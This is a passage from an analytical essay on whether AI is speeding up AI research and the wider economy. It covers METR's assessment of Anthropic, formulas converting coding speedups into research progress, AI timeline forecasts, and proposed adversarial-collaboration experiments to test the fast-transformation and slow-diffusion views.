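Research is the other exception, because it affects how fast productivity grows as well as its present level. Suppose research accounts for 3% of an economy's costs and discoveries raise productivity by 1% a year. If AI halves the cost of research, the formula gives a one-time gain of 1.5%. But if researchers use the saving to make twice as many discoveries, productivity could grow by 2% a year instead. It would then be 10% higher after ten years than with 1% growth, and 34% higher after 30. The gain would be smaller if discoveries became harder to make, or if experiments took as long as before. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that their model leaves out any effect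 of AI on scientific progress.

Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate is weak evidence against the fast-transformation view because it is based on the assumptions that AI will affect less than 5% of work and will not speed up research. Someone who expects AI to automate most skilled work could agree that the gain would be small under those assumptions.

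## AI speeding up AI research inside laboratories

The estimates of national productivity leave out any effect of AI on research. People who hold the fast-transformation view expect that effect to appear first in the AI laboratories, so they can't blame small gains there on customers being slow to adopt AI. The usual barriers to adoption are weakest in the laboratories. Staff build the tools they use and get new models before the public does. They don't need a regulator's approval to change how they run an experiment, and a failed run usually wastes computing time without hurting anyone.

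A small effect under these conditions would be a serious problem for the fast-transformation view. A large effect would be easier to reconcile with the slow-diffusion view, because that view allows for a gradual increase in automated AI research.

Becker and colleagues found that many developers now refuse to work without AI, so randomised trials are of little help here. METR's fixed-task pilot avoids that problem by comparing two models, but it covers only one task. The main evidence therefore compares a laboratory's recent progress with its past progress, without a control group.

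### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

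METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case depends mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

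When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no change in pace before or after. The internal models make that explanation less plausible. But a jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

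Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document, before redaction, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section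 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors may like rapid progress. But a high figure also brings the company closer to a limit in its own safety policy.

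### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably influenced the pace in late 2025. The acceleration is the part above 1, so AI's share of it would bring the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times the old one. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

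The 80% is the least secure of METR's numbers, because the reasons for it are mostly redacted and there are rival explanations. nostalgebraist (2024) offered one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began that year, after METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same kind of training a year later.

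Evidence from Epoch AI fits this account. Three of the four measures of capability it studied have sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. The account would also help explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since their earlier progress already included OpenAI's speedup. But it does not address the redacted evidence. A single change in training methods should also increase the rate of progress only once, so the explanation will become less convincing if Anthropic's progress keeps getting faster.

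Hiring is another possible explanation. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted but METR labelled a non-AI factor.

### From more code to a faster researcher

In July, before the assessment began, Kwa inferred the uplift in value for Anthropic's researchers from the eightfold rise in merged code. The method starts from the amount of code people produce because this is also some evidence of how much they value the code.

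If M is the rise in code output, g the speedup in coding, σ the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, and U this researcher uplift, then

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would imply under these assumptions.

| Elasticity σ | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
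|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes. If extra code is of little use, researchers move to other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If extra code is very useful, they spend most of their time on it and need a smaller speedup. Kwa thinks the first row is implausible, because Anthropic's staff surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding, and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

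That conflicts with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production, although they measured a somewhat different quantity. At 0.25, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to produce an eightfold rise. Either research at Anthropic has a weaker bottleneck than ordinary software production, or much of the new code is not equivalent to the old.

The uplift depends more on the assumed share of time spent coding than on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is 1.87 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI instead of half, and 4.29 if it took 70%. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for AI helping less with important code, is about 2.5.

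Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush suggests that AI may write code 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of the code may have very little value. With both adjustments, the eightfold rise in code per person shrinks to about 2.7, and the uplift to 1.6. Kwa replies that code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, so wordiness cannot explain most of the later rise to 8. This doesn't address the concern about low-value code, because people may write more of it as writing code gets easier. Anthropic could help settle this by sampling merged code from both periods and checking how much of it researchers still used a few months later.

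### From a faster researcher to faster progress

A laboratory can have much faster researchers without making much faster progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In April, Anthropic put AI's contribution well short of a sustained doubling of its progress and said that AI helped more with engineering than with research judgement. Kwa sees no contradiction with an uplift above 2, and cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

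speedup in R&D = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research and development by 1.77. Doubling it takes an uplift of about 3.5.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so AI that speeds up only algorithmic progress must more than double its pace to double the overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better algorithms, so the labour uplift must be the square of the speedup in algorithms.

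The next table applies these steps in both directions. It assumes, as in *AI 2027*, that better algorithms account for half of all progress. The first column of numbers starts from an eightfold speedup in coding, and the second works backwards from the 1.7 that METR's figures imply.

| Quantity | Starting from coding | Starting from overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 8 | 33 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 | 5.8 |
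| Speed of progress in algorithms | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Making coding eight times as fast therefore speeds up overall progress by only about a third. Kwa's estimate and METR's are hard to reconcile if both describe the same period and AI helps only with coding. The most likely explanations are that AI improved between the spring and October, that it now also helps with choosing and interpreting experiments, or that it accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

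Cotra takes the high figures seriously. Doubling the overall pace of AI research would require a labour uplift factor of about 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift factor of about 12. This is only weak support for the high figures, because METR has found such reports hard to calibrate.

Computing power may limit further gains, but it is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast even with no more help from AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR could rule them out.

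Agents themselves also use computing power. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was spending about $7,500 a day on them by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier, according to dprkay's reading of the company's graph. Udinmwen reports $23,000 a day for top researchers in November. These figures are probably based on list prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be far lower, but spending cannot double every five weeks for long. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

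### Forecasts based on the acceleration

METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless laboratories deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

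They reached the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their earlier model that reach a 1.7-fold pace by now | February 2027 |

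The four methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Two start from the recent acceleration, and the other two use Anthropic's own data or self-reports. If AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.7, the dates in the first and last rows would be later. Lifland and colleagues' model also gives later dates when they condition on AI having sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

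They calculate that a 1.7-fold pace is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo found in July that measurable progress was still behind the scenario. The size of the lead depends on how one converts the figures. The scenario's multiplier counts only algorithmic progress, and by the arithmetic in the table above, an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, so by this rough conversion Anthropic is about on schedule.

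The acceleration surprised the forecasters too. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a 1.7-fold pace by November had less than a 4% chance. The acceleration could still favour their fast-transformation view. If a true 1.7-fold acceleration had a probability of 4% on that view and 1% on the slow-diffusion view, it would move even odds to 4:1 in favour of fast transformation. But METR might have reported the same figures if new training methods or quirks of the benchmarks had caused most of the acceleration. If that had a further 4% probability on either view, the odds would be (4 + 4) to (1 + 4), or only 8:5. These probabilities are guesses, but they show how much the conclusion depends on evidence that Anthropic has not released.

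### Messy work and the world outside

Someone who holds the slow-diffusion view can accept METR's estimate and still doubt that it applies to most work. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's time horizons have the same limitation. A laboratory can train a model on such tasks repeatedly because a computer can score each attempt, but few people can say exactly what would make a research plan or a business strategy correct.

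OpenAI's agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen. By September, OpenAI believed it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If those decisions limit the pace of research, faster execution will help less and less. On the fast-transformation view, AI is already getting better at these decisions, and the 1.7-fold pace would be hard to reach if AI helped only with coding.

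Faster research also does not remove the barriers to using its results. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI able to run an insurer's claims department would arrive in four years, and the insurer would then need ten years to change its systems, contracts and staff. If research went twice as fast, the AI would arrive in two years, but the whole change would still take 12 years, down from 14.

Much better AI might also shorten those ten years, as people who hold the fast-transformation view expect. METR's assessment can't show whether it would, because it measured how fast Anthropic improves its models, not how fast others adopt them.

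## Tests that both sides could agree on in advance

Supporters of either view can explain most of the results so far, partly because neither side said beforehand what each result would mean. Psychologists have a procedure for this problem, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and record in advance how they would interpret its possible outcomes.

### How opponents run a study together

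*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) includes a protocol for researchers who disagree, based on an earlier one by Kahneman. The opponents may ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter. They agree on a first study and try to name results that would change their minds, at least somewhat. The arbiter records their predictions and how they would interpret unexpected results. Each side may then propose one more experiment, because the first will probably be inconclusive. The arbiter controls the data and can publish even if one side stops cooperating.

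The paper also describes a completed case. People who read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone in either group. Hertwig predicted the clearer wording "and are" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it would not.

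Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Some groups also judged other descriptions, such as "high school teachers".

| Experiment | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one other description | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no other descriptions (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five other descriptions (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

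The first experiment favoured Kahneman and the second favoured Hertwig. In the third, the error returned with both wordings. Nobody had expected the effect of "and are" to depend on whether people also judged other descriptions. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by stereotype. They still disagreed about the reasons and wrote separate conclusions. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already used a similar method in a study with two opponents.

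Larger collaborations can also end without a verdict. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the two theories on 256 people, after supporters of both had agreed on what would count as a pass or a fail. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction held up completely, and supporters of one theory then published their own interpretation of the data.

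Opponents can also reanalyse existing data together, which is cheaper. Kahneman found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Their joint reanalysis, *Income and emotional well-being*, showed that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20% of people. The two AI camps could start by jointly reanalysing the data METR has published from its developer trials.

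### What the two camps have agreed on

In July 2025, people from both camps held a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others set out their points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expected that until strong AGI exists, AI would spread gradually and speed up AI research only moderately.

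The two sides also agreed that some results would do little to show which view is right. They both thought AI might beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. But they think building it requires feedback from real-world use, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research.

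The two sides no longer agree about when strong AGI will arrive. In November 2025 both thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, and the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kokotajlo now thinks AI more competent than any human expert will probably arrive before 2029. The two sides' forecasts for the next two years therefore differ, which makes a test easier to design than it was at the workshop. The essay also said the two sides were working together on measures that would distinguish their two futures early.

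### Is there a middle position?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a middle ground is hard to find because each view is a connected set of beliefs about how technology affects society. Someone who takes pieces from both may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

The two camps also disagree about which questions matter most. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats self-improving AI as central to the dispute, while Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it in their original essay. A test of the question one side considers central may therefore seem irrelevant to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve measurements of the present, since the camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now.

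Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, seems to hold a middle position. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much later than Kokotajlo expects but far too early for the slow-diffusion view. Erdil previously expected transformative AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial growth, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, although that is a different milestone from full automation.

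Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. They disagree mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps making AI research more efficient while the supply of computing power stays fixed, so that perhaps ten years of progress take six months. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

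Even the outcome would only partly settle this disagreement. It would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 50 to 20, or 2.5:1, if the explosion happens, and Erdil's by at least 80 to 50, or 1.6:1, if it doesn't.

Erdil also predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easy to check, but Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence next year, would presumably expect the same.

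### Asking everyone the same questions

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasting panels can help locate the disagreement by asking economists and AI specialists the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 "superforecasters", who have exceptional forecasting records. The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and the AI experts gave 62%. In the rapid scenario, which economists gave a 14% chance, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The median economist expected annual GDP growth of 2.5% in 2050, and only 3.5% even if the rapid scenario occurs.

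Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conclude in a working paper that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive. Disagreement about capabilities accounts for 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, according to a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Another test of what models can do would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

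Researchers can also use panels to check whose forecasts are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, a forecast that deserves less trust if its members tend to underestimate progress.

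People can make similar forecasts for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey in which some panelists attributed the data-centre boom to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues greatly. If the boom continues for a few years, both groups could be right about its size without learning who was right about its cause.

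Opponents who agree on a test also need to settle the wording of any forecast before they see results. The institute once reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it had instead asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030, and it corrected the report after criticism.

### Proposal 1: agents for randomly chosen teams

The four designs that follow are proposals that neither camp has endorsed, and their thresholds are starting points for negotiation.

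In the first test, a software company would randomly divide 300 teams into three equal groups. One would keep last year's tools, another would get the newest agents, and the third would get the newest agents and a redesigned review process. The company should assign whole teams rather than individual programmers, because when one programmer writes more code, colleagues have more to review. A larger company could add a fourth group that gets only the new review process, since that might help even without agents.

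The main outcome would be finished features that customers still use three months later. Outside engineers would grade the size of each feature without knowing which group produced it, and the company would also record outages. If teams' output typically differs from the average by 40%, comparing two groups of 100 teams gives a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way. A trial of that size could distinguish a 14% gain, as in Chen and Stratton's latest data, from a 50% gain, but not from a 20% one.

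The slow-diffusion view predicts a small gain from agents alone and a larger one where teams also change how they review code. The fast-transformation view predicts that agents alone will deliver most of the gain by taking over code review.

### Proposal 2: a paid month without AI

Two hundred programmers, analysts and consultants would each work one month with AI and one without, in random order. This design combines two METR suggestions, higher pay and assigning people rather than tasks. Participants could not withhold individual tasks from the study, but they might postpone some until their month with AI. Researchers could check for this by comparing people who started with AI to those who started without it, using only the first month's data.

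Participants would need a large payment to give up AI for a month, since half of the respondents in METR's survey valued a month of AI at 29% of their salary or more. Paying 200 participants $15,000 each would cost $3 million, and employers would also lose some output. Managers or clients would judge the value of the work without knowing which month's work was done without AI.

People who are out of practice may do badly without AI at first, which would exaggerate its benefit. If their output rises steadily during the month without AI, lack of practice probably explains part of their poor early results.

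Researchers should repeat the experiment ten months later with new participants. At the rate Kokotajlo assumes for engineers at AI laboratories, an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 3 in that time. Supporters of the fast-transformation view would have to say beforehand whether they expect similar growth outside those laboratories. The slow-diffusion view predicts much slower growth, because people would still have to spend time deciding what to do and delivering the result.

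### Proposal 3: the same firms over three generations of tools

Chen and Stratton's data could be the starting point for tracking pass-through. Firms with agents produced 44% more code and 13.7% more finished work, a pass-through of 31%. But the increase in finished work was only borderline significant, and its confidence interval runs from about zero to 27%. Even ignoring the uncertainty about code, the pass-through could be between zero and about 60%. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many similar firms.

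Both camps would approve the list of firms, the definition of finished work and the statistical analysis before the next generation of AI agents was released. Suppliers would then give firms access on randomly chosen dates, and researchers would repeat the analysis for three generations of agents.

Both sides would also have to agree on how to calculate the pass-through, the share of the gain in code that carries over to finished work. Suppose the next generation of tools raises the total gain from 44% to 120% for code and from 14% to 60% for finished work. The pass-through is then 50% of the total gain (60/120) but 61% of the additional gain (46/76). The second figure is a clearer measure of what the new tools changed.

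Pass-through should improve mainly at firms that reorganise if the slow-diffusion view is right, and at most firms within months of each release if the fast-transformation view is right.

### Proposal 4: repeated audits of AI laboratories

Outside auditors would measure the speed of research at three or more leading laboratories every six months for two years, using the same methods each time. The joint essay already calls for independent safety audits and quick publication of trends in AI capabilities, so both camps have reason to support this.

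One audit is not enough because estimates can change quickly. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts called the speedup of AI research the most important part of the *AI 2027* forecast, but estimated it at only 17% of the predicted level. METR's later estimate for Anthropic implies a speedup roughly on the forecast's schedule.

The laboratories could also randomly assign some research teams to use the previous generation's model for a month, while giving every team the same computing power. This would separate the effect of better AI from the effects of hiring and new training methods. It would also test the point Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree on. If each new model raised research output by a larger factor than the one before, with computing power fixed, the feedback loop would be getting stronger.

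If the fast-transformation view is right, AI's contribution should grow from one audit to the next at several laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slower growth, because experiments and work that is hard to specify would limit it. A very high AI contribution would count against their view of the laboratories, but not against slow adoption elsewhere.

### Results that would be awkward

| Proposal | Awkward for the slow-diffusion view | Awkward for the fast-transformation view | Time needed |
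|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for random teams | Agents alone raise finished work by 50% or more, with no rise in outages | Agents double the code but raise finished work by less than 10% | 15 months |
| Paid month without AI | Uplift in value exceeds 2.5 across whole jobs | Uplift stays below 1.3 in both rounds | 12 months |
| Three generations of tools | Pass-through exceeds 75% at firms that changed little else | Pass-through stays below 35% while the gain in code triples | About 2 years |
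| Laboratory audits | AI multiplies the overall pace by 4 at two laboratories | AI multiplies the pace by less than 1.5 at every laboratory | 2 years |

Each camp should also record a probability for each range of results. In the first test, for example, the slow-diffusion camp might give a 5% chance to a gain of 50% or more, while the other camp gives it 35%. Such a gain would then favour the fast-transformation view by 7:1. If the camps gave 45% and 50% respectively to a gain between 10% and 50%, they would know beforehand that a result in that range would barely favour either view. Narayanan and Kapoor have avoided long-range scenarios, but these questions concern measurements at named firms within two years.

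### What could go wrong

Models will change during any of these studies. If the company in the first test used the same agents for a year, supporters of the fast-transformation view could call the result outdated. The company could instead promise access to the newest models and log which ones people used. The test would then measure the effect of continued access to new models rather than the effect of any one model.

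Experiments may also lose their control groups because people refuse to work without AI, as METR found. Giving the control group last year's tools makes refusal less likely, but the experiment then measures only what the newer tools add. People in the control group may still use newer AI on their own phones, which would make the measured gain too small.

Companies may keep data private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. A contract could list the figures that the arbiter will publish regardless of the results, while keeping code and research plans private.

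Each side could also object that the setting was unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that software is lightly regulated, and Kokotajlo could say that ordinary companies lack the AI labs' best models. The two sides could agree to run the first test at both a software company and an insurer, and write down beforehand which objections they would still consider valid.

Vague wording allows the same kind of dispute. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* recalls Narayanan saying that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025–26 would significantly change his assessment. That period ends this month. The two sides would have needed to agree on a list of tasks, an acceptable failure rate and a judge to turn his statement into a test.
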